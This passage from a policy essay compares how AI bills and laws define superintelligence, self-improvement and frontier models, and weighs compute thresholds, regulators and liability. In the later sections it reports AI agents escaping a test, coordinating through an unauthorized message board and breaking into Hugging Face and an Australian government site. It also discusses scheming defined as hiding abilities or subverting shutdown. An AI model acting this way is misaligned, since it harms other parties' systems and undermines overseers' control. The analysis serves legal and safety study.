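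The objection that the ban is unilateral is stronger. A ban that stopped only American companies might let China take the lead. The day before the bill appeared, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the domestic pause would not wait for either. Casar acknowledged that people in the industry and elsewhere object to a mandatory pause without an international deal. He answered that letting companies set limits by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

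That is a good reply to companies that prefer voluntary commitments, but it doesn't deal with China. A better reply would be that a superintelligence nobody can control is dangerous whoever builds it, so coming second is no worse than coming first. This argument fails if the winner could control the superintelligence, because it would then matter enormously who built it first.

### A tool that may be too blunt

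The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wants Congress to act on superintelligence but did not endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but "a more measured approach is necessary". Earlier in September, he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

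The bill already contains much of what a more measured approach might include. It has an expert board, charters, advance plans and approval before release, and all of these would still work if Congress deleted the ban on superintelligence. The department could refuse permission for anything it considered too dangerous. The main effect of banning superintelligence by name is therefore that the department could not approve one even if its own experts thought it safe.

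Whether that is an advantage depends on how much one trusts the department. Companies spend heavily on lobbying, and a future president could appoint a secretary who wanted to win the race. A flat prohibition would be harder to weaken than a licensing system, but also harder to correct if the definition proved wrong. The definition's treatment of the 70-task system suggests that it needs correcting.

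Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had earlier proposed a halt to building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed a law on AI safety. Data centers are easier to define than superintelligence, since an inspector can identify one without a theory of intelligence. But the halt would also stop a lot of work that nobody considers dangerous, such as recommending films.

### Casar's "skinny" bill

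In November, a day after METR published its findings about Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress, and that some Republicans might support it. He said that until the country had better control of the situation, it could not let the process "go unabated". That sounds like a temporary measure, unlike the permanent ban in the larger bill.

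*Reason* reports that when Casar was asked how the new ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill. But that bill never defines "superintelligence." A short bill would have to define it, and the definition would largely determine the bill's effect.

| What the skinny bill might ban | Would it cover Anthropic's work in autumn 2026? |
|---|---|
| AI research with no human intervention | No |
| AI doing most of a company's AI research under only high-level supervision | Not on the August figure of 26% |
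| Any system that can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research | Probably |

The first version is the easiest to defend but also the easiest to avoid, because a company could keep one employee to approve each new model. The third version would require the leading companies to change how they work as soon as it took effect. It might also cover a software firm that had never trained a large model but sold a good enough coding assistant to companies that did.

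The middle version could be out of date before anyone votes on it. GovAI's figure of 26% was up from 1% five months earlier. If the share kept rising at that average pace of five percentage points a month, it would pass half in January 2027, just as the new Congress met. The share could easily rise faster or slower than that. But a drafter who chose "most" in November to stay well clear of current practice might find in the spring that the bill prohibited what had become normal practice.

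A company would also know its own percentage long before a regulator did, and would decide what to count. For example, if an agent ran 30 experiments and a researcher spent ten minutes choosing among the results, the agent did almost all of the work measured by hours, but perhaps half of it measured by importance.

### Other definitions in bills and treaties

S. 2938, by contrast, would set up a federal testing program for advanced AI and instruct it to assess artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously over long periods, match human cognition in most domains and modify itself. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* adds that the government would plan for the most extreme cases, with options including nationalization.

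The Sanders bill uses similar elements but covers far more. It makes self-modification, which is only one part of the definition in S. 2938, illegal by itself. A loose definition also does more damage in the Sanders bill, because an engineer may go to prison if a prosecutor wrongly targets a harmless system, while the same mistake under S. 2938 wastes a few weeks of testing.

The nonprofit ControlAI, which warns of extinction from superintelligence, drafted Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament. It is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

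A treaty needs a definition clear enough that governments will apply it in the same way even if they distrust each other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025 that defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition is very close to the second half of the one in the Sanders bill, and inspectors could not test for it in either China or the United States.

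But the draft treaty forbids training runs above 10^24 operations and presumes that anyone who breaks its limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to test for one. The ten thousand chips from the earlier example would reach that number in about 28 hours. A government accused of cheating could not defend itself by arguing that its model was bad at some task, because the violation would be the amount of computing used. The drawback is that the treaty would forbid many models that nobody believes could destroy anything, including some that companies have already released.

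## Using measurable stand-ins and a regulator

Under a limit on training compute, like the one in the draft treaty, inspectors don't have to decide whether a machine is superintelligent. Some American lawmakers would use such limits in domestic law instead of a ban. They think nobody's liability should depend on a contested word. They want the law to use a measurable quantity to determine which companies it covers, require those companies to test their models and report the results, and let an expert body adjust the threshold as the technology changes.

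A compute threshold picks out models worth testing without assuming that they are all dangerous, much as a cancer screening program might invite everyone over 50 without assuming that they are all ill. If the threshold picks out a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on tests and paperwork.

Before training a model, a company can also roughly calculate whether the training compute will cross 10^26 operations, but it can't be sure whether the model will deceive people.

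### Calculating training compute

A model reads its training text in *tokens*, short pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, the computer multiplies every weight, or *parameter*, by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. The computer then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

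Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) operations, or 6.3 × 10^24. Larger models trained on the same text need proportionally more.

| Parameters | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1.2 trillion | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

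The middle model would be above the European Union's threshold but below California's, so the choice of exponent matters a great deal.

The rule is only an estimate. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. A model with a trillion parameters that used 50 billion per token would need 4.5 × 10^24 operations for the same text, fewer than the 70-billion-parameter model. An error of 20% doesn't matter for most models, but it could for one at 9.5 × 10^25 operations. A company that wanted to avoid the law would have good reason to stop training near that point.

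### Where the EU, California and New York draw the line

The EU's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold of the current laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the weights secure.

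A developer can contest the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is comparably capable or influential, and a panel of scientists can alert it to such models. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, an issue of a weekly newsletter on AI, reports that the Commission has appointed 60 people to this panel. The Commission can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

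California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes. A company that slightly adapts a downloaded frontier model does not become a frontier developer, though, because a frontier developer must have used that much computing itself. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework and following it, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

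Nobody in California's government can change these definitions without the legislature. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It must prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. A definition based on compute does well on the first two criteria. One based on what a model can do would probably fail all three, so these criteria favor keeping some form of the present test.

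These reviews could also end coverage of models that are just as capable as before. The department's job is to keep the term "frontier model" on models at the frontier, so it will presumably recommend a higher threshold as models grow. If the threshold rose to 10^27 operations, a model trained with 3 × 10^26 would no longer be covered. The legislature noted in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and left those for a later law.

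New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definitions. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the first version and adopts California's definitions almost word for word. Hochul signed it in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will recommend changes to the act each year from 2028.

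### The federal bills

Three federal proposals use the same number. The oldest is S. 2938, the testing bill from Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require developers with over $500 million in revenue to hire a government-licensed auditor, who would report twice a year on whether the developers' precautions were adequate.

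Transformer called this draft the most serious AI safety bill so far and said the audits were its best part. In exchange, the draft included a three-year block on state laws about developing AI models, which many safety groups opposed.

In July, the part of the draft on frontier models became a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House sent it to committee the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since. The bill would still stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the bill's targets.

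| Law or bill | Line | Main duties | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, open to rebuttal | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents | The Commission, unless Parliament or governments object |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | The legislature, with yearly advice |
| RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 | Much the same, with faster reports | The legislature, with yearly advice |
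| S. 2938 | 10^26 | Take part in federal testing | Congress, on a proposal from the Secretary of Energy |
| Great American AI Act draft | 10^26, plus $50 million in revenue | Publish a framework, hire a licensed auditor | Congress, with yearly advice |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | The same, in tiers by size | An official at the Commerce Department, but only upward |

Supporters of this approach say experts should update the definition, but the American texts mostly let experts give only advice, which legislators may ignore. Under S. 2938, for example, Congress would have to approve any new definition by joint resolution, which requires a vote in both houses and normally the president's signature. Proposed amendments to an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by letting a new state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to a California State Assembly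 committee analysis.

This caution is defensible because the threshold decides which companies the law covers, and voters can remove legislators who set it badly. But AI is improving much faster than Congress usually amends statutes, so a number that only Congress can change may stay the same for years.

The FRONTIER Act allows the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, to raise the threshold but not to lower it. Yet it also requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold at the level that best captures dangerous models, taking into account improvements in training efficiency. Those improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let a developer reach the same ability with less computing.

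If efficiency keeps doubling about every six months, as Forethought estimates, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 6.3 × 10^24 in two years. That is far below the threshold and about the same as the 70-billion-parameter model in the first table. Allowing the threshold only to increase does protect small companies from an agency that keeps extending its reach, which is probably why the drafters chose that rule.

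### What S. 2938 does with the word "superintelligence"

S. 2938 defines the contested term "artificial superintelligence", but no company's duties depend on the definition. To qualify, a system must combine long-running autonomy, human-level performance and self-modification, or be easy to modify so that it does. Its performance need only match that of humans across "most domains or tasks". It meets the self-modification condition if it can enable software to "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change itself in ways that "could plausibly" escape human control.

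The imaginary system that beats every human on 70 of 100 tasks satisfies the second condition, but its scores alone aren't enough to tell whether it satisfies the others. The third condition is so heavily hedged that a chatbot able to rewrite its own standing instructions might meet it. The clause ends with "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity", and it is unclear whether that is a further requirement or a comment on the others.

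These faults do little damage, because a developer has to join the testing program if its model took more than 10^26 operations to train, whether or not the model is close to superintelligent. The word only defines what the program studies. Officials would advise Congress on whether AI systems could become superintelligent, and their disagreements about the definition would not lead to prosecutions.

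Two other definitions matter more to the testers, who would have to estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". One such incident is a "loss-of-control scenario". The bill lists seven kinds of loss-of-control scenario, and only the last mentions harm. Any one of them is enough, including that the system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". A chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator allows 200 meets that definition. If testers applied it literally, they would count nearly every model as losing control nearly every day, and the statistics would not help Congress tell dangerous models from those that break minor rules. The testers would have to add a scale of severity, which the bill does not include.

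The other definition, "scheming behavior", is narrower. It means that a system deceives the people who design or operate it, for example by hiding its abilities or trying to subvert a shutdown mechanism. Deceiving ordinary users doesn't count, so the benefits-office chatbot that discouraged claims on its operator's orders would not be scheming. Neither would a model that plays a swindler for a novelist.

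SB 53 sets stricter conditions for deception because meeting them creates a legal duty to report. The model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 also requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Since nobody was hurt, OpenAI apparently would not have had to report its model's break-in at Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act has no injury requirement, but it doesn't define "loss of control", so a company would have to guess how small a lapse it must report.

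S. 2938 would give the government unusual access by requiring developers to hand over their code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't set a standard that models must meet, so a developer whose model schemed in every test could still release it, as long as the company had cooperated. The sponsors wanted evidence before creating a permanent system, and the Secretary would have 360 days to recommend one, which could include licenses.

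### A bill on self-improvement that avoids the term

The clearest example of a bill that avoids a contested term dates from August 2026. Representatives George Whitesides (D-California) and Pat Harrigan (R-North Carolina) announced the bill under the title *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), contains neither "superintelligence" nor "recursive self-improvement", and it uses "self-improving" only in its short title.

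The operative text covers how far a developer used AI "to facilitate or conduct research on or development of" its new model. The government could request any figures the company already keeps on this, an estimate of how much of the work AI did "without human review", and an explanation of how the company made the estimate. Federal testers would also have to check whether the new model can do AI research by itself.

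This wording avoids most of the arguments about what counts as recursive self-improvement. A company that uses AI for a tenth of its research and one that uses it for nine-tenths would answer the same questions, so officials could see the share rise before anyone agreed on a definition. Casar's proposed ban would have to set a threshold for that share and outlaw everything above it.

But the figures could be hard to interpret. At Anthropic, AI wrote over 80% of the code and did 26% of the research with little supervision. If one developer reported the first measure and another reported the second, the first developer could look three times as automated even if both worked in the same way. The estimate of work done without human review is also ambiguous, because the bill doesn't say how much checking counts as review. Changes within one company would be more informative, if it kept counting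 in the same way.

The bill's reach is also limited. It sets conditions for the agreements under which the government tests models before release, but a developer that dislikes the questions can decline to sign one. The bill applies to "frontier" systems "as determined by the Director" of NIST, the federal standards agency, and sets no numerical threshold. Leaving the definition to one official matters little here, because a developer that disagreed with the Director would lose only an agreement it was free to refuse.

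The sponsors present the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to pace automated AI development. Better records would help pace development, but someone would still have to decide what to do if the share of work done without human review reached, say, 60%.

### Small models that learn from large ones

Compute is a good stand-in for ability only if ability requires a lot of compute. A developer can weaken that link by having a large model generate answers and training a small model to imitate them, a method called *knowledge distillation*. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of such text would take 9.6 × 10^22 operations, about a thousandth of the American threshold. The small model would not match the large one at everything, but it might come close on the tasks it was trained to do.

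The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), addressed this by also covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for its final training run cost more than $5 million. The amended act has no such clause.

The clause might have covered few models anyway. On a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, training the 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $80,000, far below the limit. Training the 70-billion-parameter model from the first table would cost $5.25 million, just above the limit, so the clause would have covered it if its developer had distilled it from a frontier model. If the rent were a tenth lower, training would cost about $4.7 million and the clause would not apply.

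By contrast, an explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act counts the computing used to generate artificial training data as training compute. If a 400-billion-parameter model generated the 2 trillion tokens, that would add 1.6 × 10^24 operations, because producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. The small model's total would then be about 1.7 × 10^24, some 18 times as high as before but still only a sixth of the EU's threshold.

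So neither rule covers an inexpensive imitation of a powerful model. Supporters can reply that dangerous abilities usually appear first in the largest models, so testing those gives everyone else some warning. At the pace of progress used above, the computing needed for a given ability falls to a sixteenth in two years. That gives a government time to prepare, but that time would be wasted if nobody acted on the test results.

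### Systems that think for longer

Many models now do better on hard problems if they write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A quick answer of 500 tokens from the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 7 × 10^13 operations. If the model reasons for a million tokens, it uses 2,000 times as much compute. Its training compute doesn't change, so it falls on the same side of every threshold in the table however long it reasons.

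S. 2938 comes close to addressing this, since its definition of "computing power" includes the power used to run a model as well as to train it. But its threshold applies only to systems "trained using" that power.

A legislature could count the computing a model uses after release, but a developer can't know before training how much thinking time customers will use. The total would also depend on the model's popularity. At 1,000 tokens each, about 45 billion answers would take the 70-billion-parameter model as much computing as its training did, even if all of them were routine. The better response is probably the EU's power to designate a model below the computing threshold, or a duty to test each model at the longest thinking time its developer offers. Both rely on tests of ability, which can be unreliable.

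### Large models that endanger nobody

The thresholds also cover models that are large but harmless. SB 53 partly addresses this by covering only "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and suited to a wide range of tasks, so a huge model that only predicts the weather would be exempt in California. S. 2938 covers any AI system above its threshold, so the same model's developer might have to give it to the Energy Department.

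Even among general models, a fixed threshold covers more of them as computing gets cheaper. The usual reply is that the duties are light. That is true for a large company, because an extra safety report costs little next to a training run of tens of millions of dollars. To spare smaller developers, most of these texts add a test of revenue or spending. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, praised it for reaching "only the handful of companies" with the most powerful models.

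Money is an imperfect measure too. SB 53's main duties depend on revenue, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing would avoid them. The FRONTIER Act also sets a minimum for spending, $1 billion over three years, but it still requires revenue above $50 million, so the same laboratory would avoid its heavier duties even if it had the most capable model in the world.

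### Whether a regulator only moves the vagueness

A critic could accept all these numbers and still say that the approach hides the hard question. The threshold determines exactly which developers need an assessment, but somebody must then decide what counts as safe enough. The FRONTIER Act requires auditors to judge whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning precautions good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

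Suppose two auditors agree that a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and that the worst realistic catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. One puts the chance of that catastrophe at 1%, for an expected loss of $10 billion, so the model passes, while the other puts it at 3%, for an expected loss of $30 billion, so the model fails. Nobody can currently measure the risk well enough to tell 1% from 3%. The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", but its definition of that term, "a present or impending catastrophic risk", won't help an official who is unsure what "imminent" means.

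*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists what the bill leaves to the Under Secretary, who would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, write the rules for licensing auditors, and decide when a change to a model is "substantial" enough to need a new assessment. The bill creates the post in a single sentence and allows 180 days for each of these tasks. If the agency missed the deadlines, or met them with rules as vague as the statute, companies still wouldn't know what the law requires of them.

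The critics are right that the vagueness remains, but it does less harm in a regulation than in a criminal ban. An agency has to publish a draft and consider comments before adopting a rule, and it can correct the rule the following year. A company unsure whether a new feature is a "substantial modification" can ask the agency before releasing it. An engineer charged under the Sanders bill might not learn what "greatly accelerate" meant until the verdict. Judges will usually uphold an agency's detailed rules if Congress has clearly told it to write them.

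Much then depends on who writes the rules and who audits the developers. New York has given broad rulemaking powers to a department that mainly supervises banks and insurers, so the department will need to hire people who understand AI models. Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would choose its own auditor, so an auditor who fails one company's model may lose other clients to someone more lenient. The bill tries to prevent this with rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly report to Congress on the auditors' independence. It could go further and let the government assign the auditors, as a court may appoint its own expert when it doesn't trust the ones the parties have paid.

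## Regulating conduct and harm without naming a kind of AI

Breaking into a company's computers is already a federal crime, whatever software the intruder uses. Some people would regulate AI mainly through laws like this, which forbid an act or make someone pay for a harm. They would keep the terms "superintelligence," "recursive self-improvement," "kill switch" and "alignment" out of statutes, and many would leave out compute thresholds too.

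### The case for laws that already exist

Courts have spent decades working out what fraud, hacking, discrimination and negligence mean. Someone who lies to a retired teacher to get her savings commits fraud whether he writes the messages himself or has a chatbot write them, and a jury can see that without hearing from an AI expert. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 doesn't mention software, but an employer whose software rejects women because they are women still violates it.

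Rules about uses also tend to last longer than rules about models. Suppose a regulator requires any program that reads hospital scans to find at least 98% of tumors. That rule works equally well for a small model and for a successor trained with a thousand times as much computing. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, somebody has to keep revising the number. According to MeriTalk, US chief technology officer Ethan Klein has urged other countries to adopt "performance-based" rules instead of centralized global regulation.

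Supporters also argue that speculative definitions favor companies that can afford lawyers. A large developer could spend two years in court arguing that its coding assistant does not "greatly accelerate" AI research, while a company with five employees would probably drop the product. This is a fair criticism of the Sanders bill, but large companies also do well when there are no new rules. Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) notes that the US government's goals largely match what the biggest AI companies want, which is less regulation or a role in writing it.

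The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar position on technical grounds. They argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so they would put more of the defenses where attacks arrive, such as in email filters. Schuett's proposal to define risky applications would also regulate uses.

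But old laws protect people only if somebody enforces them. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a test shuts out one group even though nobody intended it to. Hiring software can easily discriminate this way by learning from records of past hiring. A rejected applicant can still sue, but she may never find out that a program rejected her.

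### The White House, the G20 and the company accord

Trump has argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific rules, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). His officials have been clearer about what they oppose than about what they would do instead. On September 23, 2026, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it through a new global structure (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

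Someone could reject a UN regulator and still want a strict American one, so neither remark is an argument for regulating uses. Kratsios came closer to making that argument in New Delhi in February, when he favored local rules for specific uses, according to the summary in Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

The fullest official version of this approach is *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which ministers from the G20 group of large economies agreed in North Carolina in early September. They asked governments to apply each sector's existing rules "where appropriate", to write new rules only for gaps, and to consider what would be lost by delaying a useful technology. The document goes further than most in leaving terms out. It never mentions AI, only "emerging technologies", which it doesn't define.

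The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that under the principles, countries should avoid creating new regulators for AI, but the text of the principles contains no such advice. It also leaves room for new law on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". Senator Sanders could quote that clause in support of his bill, because a machine that resists being switched off is clearly a novel consideration.

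Outside government, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, has argued for years for regulating conduct and harm without singling out AI. In 2023 it advised governments to regulate sectors instead of technologies, and performance instead of process. On this view, a bank that refuses loans unfairly should face the same penalty whether a clerk or a model made the decision. If the law penalized only unfair decisions made by models, the bank could go back to using clerks and treat its customers no better.

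On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, signed a voluntary accord, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which presumably means nobody can sue to enforce it.

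These promises concern how a company manages itself, not how customers use its products, so the accord is closer to the audits in the FRONTIER Act than to rules on uses. The signatures are weak evidence that the companies want no new law. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, and six days earlier Amodei had asked the Security Council for common standards on testing and loss of control.

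A voluntary promise can still have legal effects. If a company falsely told the public that an independent auditor had checked its controls, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the statement as deceptive under a law from the 1930s. But a company with weak controls could probably call them "robust" without saying anything provably false, because the word is so vague.

### An AI agent that breaks out of a test

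OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good case for judging this approach because AI agents caused an ordinary kind of harm. The agents that escaped from the test coordinated through an unauthorized message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Under a conduct-based approach, a court would need to know who acted, with what intent, and which law the conduct broke. It would not need to ask whether the agents were superintelligent or how much computing had gone into training them.

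Only people and organizations can be defendants, so the law does not treat the agents as having acted. The possible defendants are OpenAI and the staff who designed, ran or supervised the test.

The main difficulty is proving intent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law that the Supreme Court interpreted in *Van Buren*, punishes whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". The testers presumably intended the agents to stay inside the test. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face to help OpenAI, a court could attribute the employee's intent to the company. No settled rule lets a court attribute a program's goals to the company in the same way, however persistently the program pursues them. Prosecutors would have a much stronger case if they could show that someone at OpenAI had noticed the intrusion and let it continue.

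| Possible claim | What the claimant must prove | Difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal hacking | Somebody intentionally entered without permission | The testers probably didn't intend it |
| A civil suit under the same act | A violation of the act and a sufficient loss | Intent again, and the act bars suits over negligent software design |
| Negligence | OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the loss | Many states limit claims for purely financial loss |
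| Breach of contract | OpenAI broke an agreement with Hugging Face | There must be an agreement that covers the conduct |

Hugging Face's best claim is probably negligence. It could argue that a careful company would have cut the test off from the internet, watched the agents and stopped them quickly. It could also cite a June incident in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government site. Reuters reports that Australia's prime minister disclosed the incident in September. If OpenAI knew about it by July, a jury could more easily find that the company should have tightened its tests. But Hugging Face's losses may be mostly staff time and investigators' fees, and courts are often reluctant to make a careless stranger pay for such losses.

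Existing law covers the incident less well than its supporters suggest. Congress could close much of the gap with one amendment making a company liable for its AI agent's intrusion as if an employee had carried it out. The amendment would be far narrower than the Sanders bill and would not require a theory of superintelligence. It would be harsh on a company that had taken every sensible precaution, unless Congress added a defense for such companies.

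Australia could apply its own hacking law to the Australian incident, but it would depend on American help to investigate because the developers, the records and probably the computers were in another country. An American amendment can't remove that dependence. The Trump administration sees some value in working with allies on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov/FCW's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Such cooperation could help Australia without a global definition of AI.

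### Harm that nobody could pay for

A court can order a company to pay for a break-in, but it can't do much about a harm that bankrupts the company or kills the people who would have sued. Anyone who thinks advanced AI might cause such a harm has a strong reason to want laws that apply before the harm occurs.

Suppose a company worth $500 billion is about to release a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $500 million. If a precaution costing $2 billion would remove the danger, society should want it, but a company that cared only about its liability would skip it. If the disaster killed everyone, the expected liability would be zero. The executives would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful apart from liability, but people sometimes risk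 their lives for a large enough reward.

How much this matters depends on whether such a disaster could really happen. Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation" in a UN speech in 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. If he is right, liability after the event may be enough. But Amodei, who signed the accord, told the Security Council that badly managed AI could be a risk "to humanity as a whole".

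One reply is to make developers buy insurance. An insurer that expected to pay for a disaster would charge reckless companies more, which would encourage care before anyone was hurt. However, insurers set prices from past claims, and there are none for disasters that have never happened. No insurer could pay $10 trillion either. Nuclear power faced a similar problem in the 1950s, and Congress responded by requiring insurance and capping what the industry would have to pay. In addition to insurance, nuclear plants need a license and government inspections.

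Strict liability would make a developer pay for certain harms even if it had been careful, as a company that uses explosives often must. Victims would not have to prove what reasonable care required. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed adding punitive damages in smaller cases to account for disasters too large for anyone to pay for. If courts expected one $10 trillion catastrophe for every 100,000 smaller incidents of the same kind, they would add $100 million ($10 trillion ÷ 100,000) to the damages in each smaller case. Companies would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe could put them out of business.

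The arithmetic is sound, but a judge would need a basis for the figure of 100,000, and experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. Another obstacle is that the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten times the compensation or more. If a break-in cost its victim $2 million, punitive damages of $100 million would be 50 times the compensation.

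The most promising reply is to regulate how tests are run, which would be a real improvement on waiting for a lawsuit. A statute could require anyone testing an AI agent's hacking skills to check that the test is sealed off from outside systems, watch the agents while they run, and warn the owner of any computer the agents enter. The law already punishes drunk drivers who don't hit anyone, so it could also punish people for careless tests that happen to cause no harm.

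The G20's principles, by contrast, suggest faster approval for pilot projects because "supervised environments carry lower risk". That is probably true of testing a delivery drone over an empty field, but the Hugging Face break-in began during a test.

Lawmakers would also have to decide who owes the duty. If it applied to every test of every agent, a student trying out a shopping assistant might need a monitoring plan. Limiting it to hacking tests would exempt the student, but would miss an agent that escaped while doing something else. Limiting it to powerful agents would require a compute threshold or a test of ability, both of which supporters of this approach had hoped to avoid.

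### "Use", "deployer", "autonomous" and "reasonable care"

Even the word "use" can be disputed. The US Supreme Court split over whether a man who offered to trade a gun for cocaine had "used" the gun. A law that covered only the use of AI products might not have applied to OpenAI's agents, because they were in a test. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". It is unclear whether the exemption covers a laboratory test that reaches the real world by accident.

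The AI Act calls an organization that uses an AI system under its authority a "deployer", and gives it different duties from the "provider" that supplies the system. The hospital whose agent orders too much insulin is clearly a deployer. But suppose a software firm built the agent on another company's model, and the hospital's staff later rewrote the agent's instructions. Under the act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so the parties would argue over whether a few new paragraphs of instructions counted as a substantial modification. Without such a law, the hospital, the firm and the model's developer could blame one another.

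A company sued over harm caused by its AI agent may argue that the customer was in charge, even if it advertised the agent as autonomous. Or it may argue that the agent did the damage by itself. California barred the second defense in a law that took effect in January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This is good drafting because a judge doesn't have to decide how autonomous the system was. The claimant still has to prove everything else, including carelessness in a negligence claim.

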